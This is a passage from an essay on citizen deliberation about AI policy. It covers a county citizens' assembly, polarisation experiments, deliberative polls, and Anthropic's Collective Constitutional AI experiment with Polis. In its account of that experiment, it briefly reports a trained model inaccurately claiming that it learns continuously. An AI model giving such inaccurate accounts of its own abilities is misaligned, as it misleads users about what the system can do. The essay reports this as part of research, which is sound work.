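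Organisers can also exclude a view through the *remit*, the question they set for the assembly. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood replied that they had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the facilitators added them to the final report as an appendix. Every assembly needs such a limit, but letting members vote on changing the remit at the end of the first weekend would be fairer than leaving the decision to the facilitators.

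### The vote and the county's response

Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80% to pass. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Among other things, they wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and the county to set up an oversight board. The final report also lists proposals that won more than half the votes but less than 80%.

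With 29 voters, the 80% rule means that a proposal needs 24 votes and any six people can block it. This protects minorities from rules they strongly dislike, but makes it hard for them to pass rules they need and others don't care about. It also favours cautious wording. The only proposal with unanimous support was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, and hardly anyone would argue for using it elsewhere. A proposal that AI should be a tool for employees, and not a way to replace a whole department or class of jobs, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote, with 11 of the chosen members absent.

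The council had to consider the proposals but not to adopt them. HeraldNet reported in January that the council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out and explain why it accepted or rejected each one. The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Councillor Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that filing the recommendations away would be "a disappointment". New America's notice for a discussion of the assembly on 2 November mentions the 35 approved proposals but no county rule based on them. Legislation takes time to write, so the lack of a rule isn't evidence of failure. A published list of accepted and rejected proposals, with reasons, would be a better sign of influence than formal recognition.

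The organisers also arranged for an evaluation by FIDE North America, which specialises in citizens' assemblies. According to the National Civic League's announcement, FIDE's role also included advising on the design, although HeraldNet called the evaluation independent. An evaluator with no part in the design would be more convincing, particularly on who stayed away.

### Joining a large group to a small one

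Members of a 40-person assembly have time to think, but an assembly that small can easily miss a small group. A survey of 1,000 people is more likely to include such groups but gives respondents less time to think. Some designs combine the two, including Waves, which the British think tank Demos tested with Camden Council in London between September 2025 and March 2026. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the programme, according to the council. The subject was adult social care, so the trial provides evidence about the method but not about AI policy.

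Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes four phases. First, more than 1,200 residents answered an online question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Second, 41 of them, selected at random to reflect Camden's population, discussed the resulting priorities in three online sessions. Third, the organisers asked the wider public to comment on the group's ideas. Fourth, the group considered those comments and reached its conclusions.

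If the 1,200 had been a random sample, a group making up 2% of the population would have had about 24 people in the first phase, enough to raise a problem that 41 people might never think of. The third phase gives the public a chance to object before the conclusions are final. But Demos drew the 41 from people who had chosen to answer an online question from the council. Quotas could correct the group's age balance but not its members' interest in local affairs or comfort with computers. Inviting the smaller group by a separate postal lottery, as Snohomish did, would keep the benefit of the large phase without passing its bias on to the smaller group.

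Waves also tested whether small groups need a facilitator. If they do, a thousand people at tables of eight would need 125 facilitators. In some sessions a trained person led the discussion, and in others participants managed it themselves while software prompted those who hadn't spoken. In the self-managed sessions, between 83% and 93% of respondents agreed that they'd had opportunities to share their ideas. If all 41 participants answered, between three and seven people in each session didn't agree, and they may be the people the organisers most wanted to hear from. One participant noticed two others who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Demos itself thinks the case for doing without facilitators is unproven, which seems right.

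### Should the most affected people have more seats?

All these designs aim for *descriptive representation*, where the panel resembles the population. The alternative is to give extra weight to the people the decision affects most. Camden Council's *Take part in Britain’s largest digital democracy trial* (2026) invited residents aged 16 and over, whether or not they had direct experience of care. Another organiser might have reserved half the seats for people who receive or provide care.

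When a panel resembles the county's population, its conclusions can stand for what the whole county might think if everyone had 40 hours to study the question. Extra seats for the people most affected weaken that claim. Somebody also has to decide who those people are, and for AI in local government the candidates include emergency callers, drivers photographed by number-plate cameras and staff who might lose their jobs. Whoever draws up that list has considerable power over the result, and well-organised groups will lobby to be on it.

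However, most residents will rarely notice how their county uses AI, while a few could lose a benefit or a job because of it. Those few know more about how such decisions go wrong, but allocating seats in proportion to population gives them almost none. The county's own employees, for example, had no reserved seats and no witness to speak for them, although they had the most to gain from the proposal that AI should not replace whole departments or classes of jobs. The proposal narrowly failed.

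The effect of extra seats depends on the voting rule. If an organiser gave ten of 40 seats to a group that is 2% of the population, the group would have 12.5 times its proportional share. Under a simple majority, its members could still easily be outvoted. Under Snohomish's 80% rule, nine people out of 40 can block a proposal, so the ten could block any proposal they all opposed.

The panel should resemble the public if the aim is legitimacy, but affected people are more useful than a cross-section for finding harms that officials have missed. To serve both aims, organizers could keep a representative panel, guarantee small groups at least two or three seats, and let the most affected people testify and comment on the drafts before the vote. The Snohomish members recommended something similar for the future, an oversight board of technical experts, community members and county employees.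 This would include staff in the discussion, which the assembly didn't do.

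## Does deliberation weaken echo chambers or make new ones?

Discussion can drive an assembly's members apart as well as bring them together. Experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on who is in each group and how organisers run the discussion.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the best-known statement of the idea, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains group polarisation by two mechanisms.

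When most people in a group favour a proposal, they know and bring up more arguments for it than against it. Suppose each member arrives knowing three reasons for the proposal and one against. After an hour of discussion, a member might know nine reasons for it and two against. Support hardens because members have heard a skewed sample of the arguments, even though they may all have listened carefully and learned something true.

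The other mechanism is comparison with peers. People want the group to think well of them, so they notice where others stand and adjust their own positions. Someone who considers herself strict about AI may find that the others are stricter, and become stricter herself to keep up. This can happen even if nobody gives reasons for their views.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested the effect of deliberation on 63 people from two Colorado cities. Groups from liberal Boulder and groups from conservative Colorado Springs each discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. People within each group also agreed with each other more than before, so an organiser who measured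 only that agreement could have mistaken the day for a success.

A one-sided pool of arguments is a small version of Nguyen's epistemic bubble, and adding the missing arguments should help. Neither mechanism of polarisation requires distrust of outsiders, so a group can polarise without being an echo chamber. Where distrust is already strong, adding the other side's arguments may do little good. *Don't Talk to Me*, a study of people who used neo-Nazi forums, found that those with politically different friends and acquaintances offline tended to be more extreme, as Nguyen's account would predict. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so the extreme views may have come first and caused the political differences with friends.

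### What rules and moderators can do

Organisers could never safely let people with a shared position meet on their own if discussion among like-minded people always made them more extreme. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) tested for this effect in Finland. They used a survey to find people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration, invited them to discuss it, and randomly assigned them to either an *enclave*, where everyone was on the same side, or a mixed group with four people from each side.

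People with anti-immigrant views became more tolerant, even when everyone else in their group shared those views. This is the opposite of what happened in Colorado. Grönlund and colleagues also found that people learned about as much in the enclaves as in the mixed groups. They credit the norms of deliberation, such as giving reasons and listening with respect. But the organisers ran both kinds of group as deliberations, so the experiment can't show how the enclaves would have behaved without those norms.

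To find out, researchers need to vary the rules within like-minded groups, as Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund designed an experiment to do in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*. In *Samtal om svenskan*, a related study of conversations about the Swedish language in Finland, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) concluded that discussion rules with moderation counteract polarisation in like-minded groups. A printed list of rules on each table may be less effective, which is another reason for caution about groups without facilitators, like those in the Camden trial.

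### America in One Room

In September 2019, organisers brought a random sample of American registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. It was a *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in moderated groups and question experts, then survey them again. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants don't have to agree on recommendations.

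Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that 523 of the 526 participants finished. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without attending. Everyone rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a proposal as extremely polarised if at least 15% of one party scored it 0, at least 15% of the other scored it 10, and most of each party leaned the same way as those members. Of the 47 proposals, 26 met this definition.

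After the weekend, the parties' average scores were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and some of the shifts were very large. The narrowing was statistically significant on 19 proposals, and on 20 when the researchers compared it with the control group, whose views barely moved.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
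| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

People who began at the ends of the scale also moved towards each other on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would happen anyway, since someone who starts at 10 can only stay or go down. The comparison with the control group allows for this, and the change was still significant on every proposal. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, a later account by the organisers, gives 26 out of 26 as the overall result, but that figure holds only for people who started at the extremes.

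The organisers tried to block both causes of polarisation. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials, and moderators raised arguments that a group had missed without giving their own opinions. Participants didn't vote by show of hands and the final questionnaire was confidential, so they could change sides without telling anyone. Members of the Snohomish assembly also voted privately, but they had already annotated each other's draft rules on the walls.

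It's hard to tell which of these features mattered most, because every participant in Dallas got all of them. Reading alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that separated the information from the discussion. People in those polls who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Participants also came to like the other party more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings stayed about the same. Participants' ratings were still low afterward, but they rose most among people with the most extreme opinions.

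But an echo chamber depends on distrust, which can persist even when people like each other. Someone can enjoy a weekend with a political opponent and still believe that the opponent's sources lie. Fishkin and colleagues mention an earlier deliberative poll in Northern Ireland that comes closer to measuring trust. Protestants and Catholics came to see each other's community as more "trustworthy" and "open to reason". This is encouraging evidence that deliberation can weaken an echo chamber. But people had to agree to attend, and those who most distrust the other side are probably the most likely to refuse.

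### How long the change lasted

By July 2020, ten months after the Dallas weekend, most of the change in opinion had gone. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July, a reversal of about 70%. Across all the issues, the lasting effect disappeared when the researchers compared participants with the control group. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

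In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this puzzling gap to a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics in general and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing.

Some of the gap probably existed before anyone went to Dallas. The participants were more liberal and better educated than the control group, with about 3 points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans. These differences could explain perhaps 8 of the extra 24 points. The weekend may well have caused some of the rest, but it's strange that votes moved so far when opinions on policy had mostly moved back.

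Whether the fading matters depends on the purpose of the deliberation. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a consultation needs people's considered judgment while the arguments are fresh, and that this judgment can still be good advice after people have forgotten how they reached it. That seems right for an AI company that wants to know what informed people think of a proposed rule. It is little help to someone who hopes deliberation will break up echo chambers, because people go home to the same friends and the same news.

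### Deliberative polls on AI

Fishkin's group at Stanford has since held several deliberative polls on AI, many of them with technology companies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023. Participants rated 38 proposals before and after deliberating, and the researchers compared the participants with a control group.

A newer forum, held online in November 2025, was about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. It involved 503 people in the United States and India and six companies, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the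 agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than guess them from location or language.

These findings can be useful to developers, but they don't show that deliberation reduced disagreement. Neither announcement gives before-and-after figures. Even a large change in the average wouldn't show less disagreement, since all 503 people could become more cautious and still disagree as much as before. The organisers would need to report the gap between people who arrived hopeful about AI and people who arrived hostile to it, both before and after deliberation.

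The forum's remit may also have limited which arguments people heard. Meta says the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that companies will offer agents. Outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. But even with balanced materials, someone who thinks companies shouldn't release agents yet would have had trouble fitting that view into a discussion of those questions.

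A poll in October 2025 was closer to ordinary lawmaking. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. The control groups had 273 and 67 members, respectively. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, participants and controls would have to differ by about 9 percentage points nationally, and about 18 in Colorado, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The poll could therefore detect shifts as large as the biggest ones in Dallas, but could easily miss smaller ones.

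### Who gets to speak in a mixed group

Adding people with different views widens the pool of arguments only if those people speak and the others take them seriously. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that this often doesn't happen, because deliberation favours people who already know how to sound calm and reasonable, and they tend to have higher status. She wanted more room for testimony, where people describe what happened to them without having to turn it into an argument.

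Organisers can reduce inequality in who speaks and who has influence. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) varied the number of women in small groups and the voting rule. They found a substantial gender gap in speaking and influence, but it disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously and when groups with many women decided by majority rule. If this applies to other minorities, a lone member gets more of a hearing when the group can't decide without her. Under Snohomish's 80% rule, with 29 people voting, a proposal could pass with as many as five opposed.

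Another remedy is to let people meet first in an enclave, a group of others in their own situation. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, in *Talking with like-minded people*, write that enclaves can be protected spaces where people who find political disagreement difficult can take part more easily. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) went further, arguing that public forums should include enclaves of disempowered people. Their evidence was a case study in which such a group considered a range of views and did not polarise.

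The aim of including excluded groups conflicts with the aim of preventing echo chambers. For example, if eight Deaf residents met on their own to discuss their county's automated emergency line, they might discover that they had all had the same problem, which each had put down to bad luck. But with nobody there who knows why the line works as it does, they might also convince each other that the county doesn't care. If they were spread across eight mixed tables instead, they would hear the county's reasons, but each would have to explain the problem alone.

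Holding the enclave before the mixed discussion could provide some of the benefits of both. In the enclave, a moderator should bring in the arguments of people who aren't there, and members should write down experiences and questions without taking a vote. If they vote, they may feel bound to defend a position in the mixed stage, and changing their minds would feel like betraying friends. In the mixed stage, organisers could place them in pairs at four tables, so that nobody is the only enclave member at a table. A confidential final vote would also help.

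There is still little evidence for this sequence. The Finnish immigration experiment put each person in either an enclave or a mixed group, but not both, so it can't show whether people keep the confidence they gain in an enclave once they join a mixed group. An assembly could test this by offering an enclave meeting to a random half of its most affected members. Organisers could then compare how much each half spoke in the mixed groups and how often other members took up their points.

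Some groups don't need an enclave. AI safety researchers already work mostly with each other, without a moderator to raise the missing arguments, so they need mixed discussion more. A person who lost a benefit because of an algorithm, however, may never have met anyone else in the same position. Giving every side the same amount of time alone would mostly help the groups that are already organised, even though it would look fair.

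### Less division, more knowledge, better judgement

A deliberative process can reduce division, teach people facts or improve their judgement without doing the other two. In Boulder, the members of each group became less divided among themselves but moved further from the views of people in Colorado Springs. In Dallas, the share of Democrats who opposed cutting refugee numbers rose from 58% to 75%, a shift further towards their own party's side. The two parties still ended up closer on that question because Republicans moved more in the same direction.

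Knowledge sometimes reduces division. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) retells Fishkin's explanation for the change on immigration. Many Republicans in Dallas had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no tax and committed crimes, but they learned that these immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. The Finnish enclaves learned as much as the mixed groups, however, so learning doesn't require opponents in the group. Facts like these also can't settle how many immigrants a country should admit.

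Judgement is the hardest of the three to measure. Fishkin and colleagues treat departing from party loyalty as one sign that people have considered a proposal on its merits. It's a reasonable sign of independence, but people can also reject their party's position for a bad reason. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) reject the usual assumption that moderation is good and polarisation suspicious. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, they found no difference in social background, thinking or emotional profile between people who became more extreme and people who moderated.

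Their objection is especially important for AI safety. If there is strong evidence that a system is dangerous, people who learn about it should become more worried, and a process that moved everyone's views back to the middle would have failed.

Some researchers measure the quality of the discussion instead. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some people talked to an AI chatbot that helped them think through their views without steering them, some reflected alone and some did neither. Revel scored the discussions on an index that rewards justified arguments, respect for counterarguments and attempts to reach agreement.

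The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups with no reflection and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen no-reflection group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. The effect was largest in groups that disagreed, and people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them. The improvement is modest but useful, and the chatbot is very cheap. People argued better, though a well-argued discussion can still reach the wrong answer.

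Organisers could test more directly whether deliberation improves judgement by asking some questions whose answers can be checked. For example, members of a county assembly could predict, before and after deliberating, how often an AI system will make mistakes over the next six months. If their predictions became more accurate, that would be better evidence of improved judgement than any change in how much they agreed.

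### People who weren't there

Only 523 people deliberated in Dallas, so any effect on the country's echo chambers would depend on what reached everyone else. The control group's opinions hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of whether the event influenced people who did not attend, because the group came from a national sample and few of its members are likely to have known a participant.

In principle, participants could influence people at home. Their friends already trust them, whereas Matthew Stevenson had to earn Derek Black's trust. But the participants' opinions faded within ten months, which suggests that friends and news sources may have influenced them more than they influenced their friends. Future organisers could test this by also surveying some of the participants' friends and relatives.

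Fishkin's preferred answer is to have far more people deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national Deliberation Day, when citizens would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. A country with 200 million adults would need about 15 million groups of the size used in Dallas, each with a moderator. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* therefore examines whether an online AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the same effects as an in-person deliberative poll.

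Publicising the results is much cheaper, and researchers have tested what happens when people see them on television or in print. Publicity could help people in a bubble, but people in an echo chamber may hear that 500 strangers changed their minds after a weekend with experts and conclude that the experts manipulated the participants.

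## How can a thousand people write the rules for a chatbot?

Organisers can involve many more people if the participants never have to talk to each other. On Polis, participants only vote on statements and add their own, so a thousand people can take part without moderated discussions. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. It was a research model, and training it didn't commit Anthropic to using those principles in its products.

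The experiment used a training method called Constitutional AI. A developer writes a *constitution*, a list of principles for the model to follow. The model produces pairs of responses to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Training then makes the model more likely to respond in the preferred way. Because the principles are in ordinary English, people with no technical background can read them, argue about them and write their own.

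### Collecting the rules

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers started the voting with 21 *seed statements* as examples, because people in earlier trials had been confused about what to propose. They based seven on Anthropic's existing constitution and made some of the others deliberately controversial, such as one that would have the AI put the common good before individual rights.

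Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to vote on at least 30 before adding one of their own. The instructions told them they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab".

The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, and reworded some that were unclear. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. Even if all the votes had been on these 275, the average participant would have voted on only 14% of them.

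### How Polis sorts people into groups

Polis dates from 2012, and Taiwan's government is its best-known user. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the software works. The software keeps a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote of the people who have. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, because their rows would be almost entirely averages.

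Next, the software draws a map. Each person's position starts with 275 coordinates, one for each statement. A standard technique called principal component analysis reduces these to two by finding the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who voted alike end up close together. The averages would make anyone with few votes look like a moderate, so the software moves those people outwards, multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of the 275, the factor is about 2.7.

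Finally, the software divides the map into opinion groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, and moves the centres closer to their members. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. In the Anthropic experiment it found two groups. The published chart shows 708 members in one and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094, but the sample was 1,002.

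The software always reports at least two groups, even if everybody holds similar views. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the reported groups also depend on the order of events, because each update starts from the result of the previous one. The downloadable data don't include those earlier results. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Neither number is necessarily right, but a finding that "the public has two camps" shouldn't depend on when the votes came in. Huang and colleagues published their data and calculations, so other researchers can check how much the groups in that study would change.

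Grossi (2026) objects to the method on democratic grounds in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Filling in missing votes gives people opinions they never expressed, and in this experiment it would fill in about 86% of the table. The grouping step can also put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

### Scoring for agreement across groups

The researchers used the opinion groups to choose the rules. They ranked statements by *group-aware consensus*, a score that is high only when every group tends to agree with a statement. To calculate it, the software estimates, for each group, the probability that a member agrees, then multiplies these probabilities.

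Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%, and they vote on two statements.

| Statement | Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 40% | 86.4% | 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.39 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

A simple count of votes would put X slightly ahead, but group-aware consensus puts Y far ahead because most of the smaller group doesn't agree with X.

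Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 from the public too. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723, which Y would pass and X would fail. Since no probability can be higher than 1, a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in both groups to get in.

This protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. The score also depends on the number of groups. With 86% agreement in each of three groups, Y would score 0.64. The cutoff would also have changed, because the researchers chose it by counting ideas, but statements with one dissenting group would have lost places to other statements.

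Late suggestions can miss the cutoff even when nobody votes against them, because too few people have voted. Small and colleagues estimate the probability of agreement as the number of agreeing votes plus one, divided by the total number of votes plus two, so a statement with no votes starts at one half. If only four people in each group had seen a new suggestion and all eight agreed, each group's estimate would be 5/6 and the score would be 0.69, which is below the cutoff.

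The researchers then merged overlapping statements and rewrote them as training instructions, producing a public constitution of 75 principles. They estimated that about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own "standard" constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Some principles were very vague, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable". Another was to choose the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

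### How much did people really agree?

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. The median statement had a group-aware consensus of 0.70. Median polarisation was 0.25 on their scale, where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split. If nobody passes, 0.25 corresponds to a vote of about 87% to 13%.

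High agreement is normal on Polis, however. Gelauff found that 81.7% of 21,432 statements on a wide range of subjects drew more agreement than disagreement. One possible reason is the order in which people see statements. The formula that Polis was meant to follow in 2023 favoured popular ones. Under that formula, a statement with ten agreements would be 121 times as likely to be shown next as one with ten disagreements, all else equal. If the modified version of Polis in this experiment kept the formula, unpopular statements would have had much less chance of collecting votes.

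People also find it easy to agree on generalities. In *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), the leader of a Dutch civic group says it gave up on Polis after one trial because it couldn't see any connection between the statements in the consensus the software had identified. Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because people vote on isolated statements without discussing them.

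That seems too harsh for a rule like "The AI should not lie", which means something on its own. But two people can both vote for "The AI should be fair" even though one wants it to treat everyone identically and the other wants it to make up for past discrimination. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and suggest asking participants to judge particular cases to see whether they still agree.

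### What the public's rules did to the model

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the principles.

The models were almost equally capable. Human raters also compared responses from each pair of models 500 times, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores. In this rating system, which comes from chess, a bigger gap between two scores means the higher-scoring model wins more often.

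| Test, according to Huang and colleagues | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The gap in harmlessness was just large enough to be statistically significant. The measure is labelled "harmfulness" in the paper's table but described as harmlessness in the text. If the text is right, the public's model did slightly worse. The gap of 22 Elo points means raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time, a difference few users would notice. Still, the paper's conclusion that the two models were equivalent in harmlessness is a little generous.

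The most favourable result was on social bias. The researchers used BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Huang and colleagues think the public's principle on accessibility may explain that improvement.

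All nine results point the same way, which is encouraging, but the researchers showed the scores only in a bar chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to determine. They also trained only one model on each constitution, and a second pair might have shown a smaller gap. The improvement may also have come from the public's many principles about impartiality making the model more likely to answer that it can't tell, which is correct when a question lacks information. That would be an improvement on such questions, but it might not carry over to a task like ranking job applicants, where the model has to choose.

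On survey questions about politics, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' views than the standard model. This was true for every group from very conservative to very liberal, so the model hadn't moved towards either side. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with its rules on objectivity.

On contentious topics with a factual answer, however, the public's model answered more directly. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landings were real, while the standard model replied that it had no view on "controversial claims". When they asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public's model answered yes and the standard model declined to advise. Two of the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the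 models differed.

When the researchers asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be learning continuously. The standard model correctly answered that it didn't learn from new experiences. The public constitution contains a principle about learning from mistakes and several about telling the truth, but no rule for which takes priority when they conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

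### Did the model follow its constitution?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures how well either model followed its principles. This is the most important measurement missing for a claim that the public shaped the model, because a model could become less biased for reasons unrelated to the rules, or fail to follow half of them without any effect on its mathematics score.

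*C3AI* (2025) reports a more direct test, though on small models and with the principles in Anthropic's constitution. The researchers trained the models to follow a constitution, then had an AI judge compare their responses with those of the original model, one principle at a time. On some specific rules against bad behaviour, the judge preferred the trained models' responses in more than 55% of comparisons. On abstract principles about benefiting humanity and ethical sensitivity, it preferred them in fewer than 35% and usually rated the original model's responses higher.

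This could be a problem for the public constitution, because more than half of its principles encourage good qualities and many are abstract. Larger models may be much better at interpreting such principles. An organiser could also ask participants to say what a rule would forbid in practice, which would make the rule easier to follow and check.

### Who and what the design left out

The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it. They added this screen because trials without it produced more spam and low-quality suggestions. They didn't expect it to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the screen required considerably more than having heard of it. A 70-year-old in the sample met the age quota, but she also followed AI news. Others her age may have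 to deal with a chatbot at their bank without knowing what it is. Huang and colleagues recommend more education for communities with little experience of AI, which would be better than leaving them out.

The researchers set no quota for race because the survey company's tools couldn't track it. They also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that a few participants spoke for a whole group. Those are good reasons, but readers can't tell from the published results whether Black participants, for example, supported the same rules as everyone else.

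The researchers removed some ideas before the vote, including "The AI should report illegal activity", which they cut because a model can't do that just by having a different constitution. This makes sense for a list of training principles, but whether a chatbot should report its users is an important question for the company that runs it, and the public's answer would have been worth recording. The researchers could have kept a separate list of such proposals, much as the Snohomish assembly put its environmental recommendations in an appendix.

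The scoring method can also fail minorities, because Polis groups people only by how they vote. For example, 10% of participants might share a disability and all reject a proposed rule, but be spread evenly across both opinion groups because they disagree with each other about everything else. If everyone else supports the rule, agreement is 90% in each group and the score is 0.81, well above the cutoff. An evenly spread minority would need to be about 15% of participants to block a rule. If the same 10% formed their own opinion group, their opposition would bring the score close to zero.

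*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern users who disagree with those principles. Group-aware consensus requires more than an ordinary majority, but the objection still applies to anyone whose group the software doesn't detect.

People outside the sample had even less protection. The standard constitution has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. The researchers offered a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but the public's 75 principles include no such principle. This is less surprising because every participant lived in the United States, but people in many other countries use American chatbots.

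The public's list also barely covers some of the risks that most worry AI safety researchers. Most of the last 15 principles in the standard constitution are about threats to humanity or an AI system's own desires, including self-preservation and power. The public asked for a model that wouldn't threaten or rule over humans. But none of its principles mentions self-preservation or self-replication, perhaps because few people would think of these without a briefing.

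### Questions without a consensus

Choosing rules by consensus also leaves out the questions that people most disagree about. Two of the seed statements were opposites, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty, and neither won enough support across the groups to be included. The model still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination, and without guidance from the constitution, its answer will depend on the rest of its training, which the developer controls.

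Computer scientists have proposed other ways of choosing statements. Grossi describes a proportional approach, in which a group with 20% of the participants would get about 15 of the 75 places, provided its members agreed on that many statements. One version gives 1 point for the first chosen statement that a person supports, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Each unrepresented person who gets a first statement therefore adds more points than each member of the majority who gets a tenth. Another approach aims to maximize the number of participants who support at least one chosen statement.

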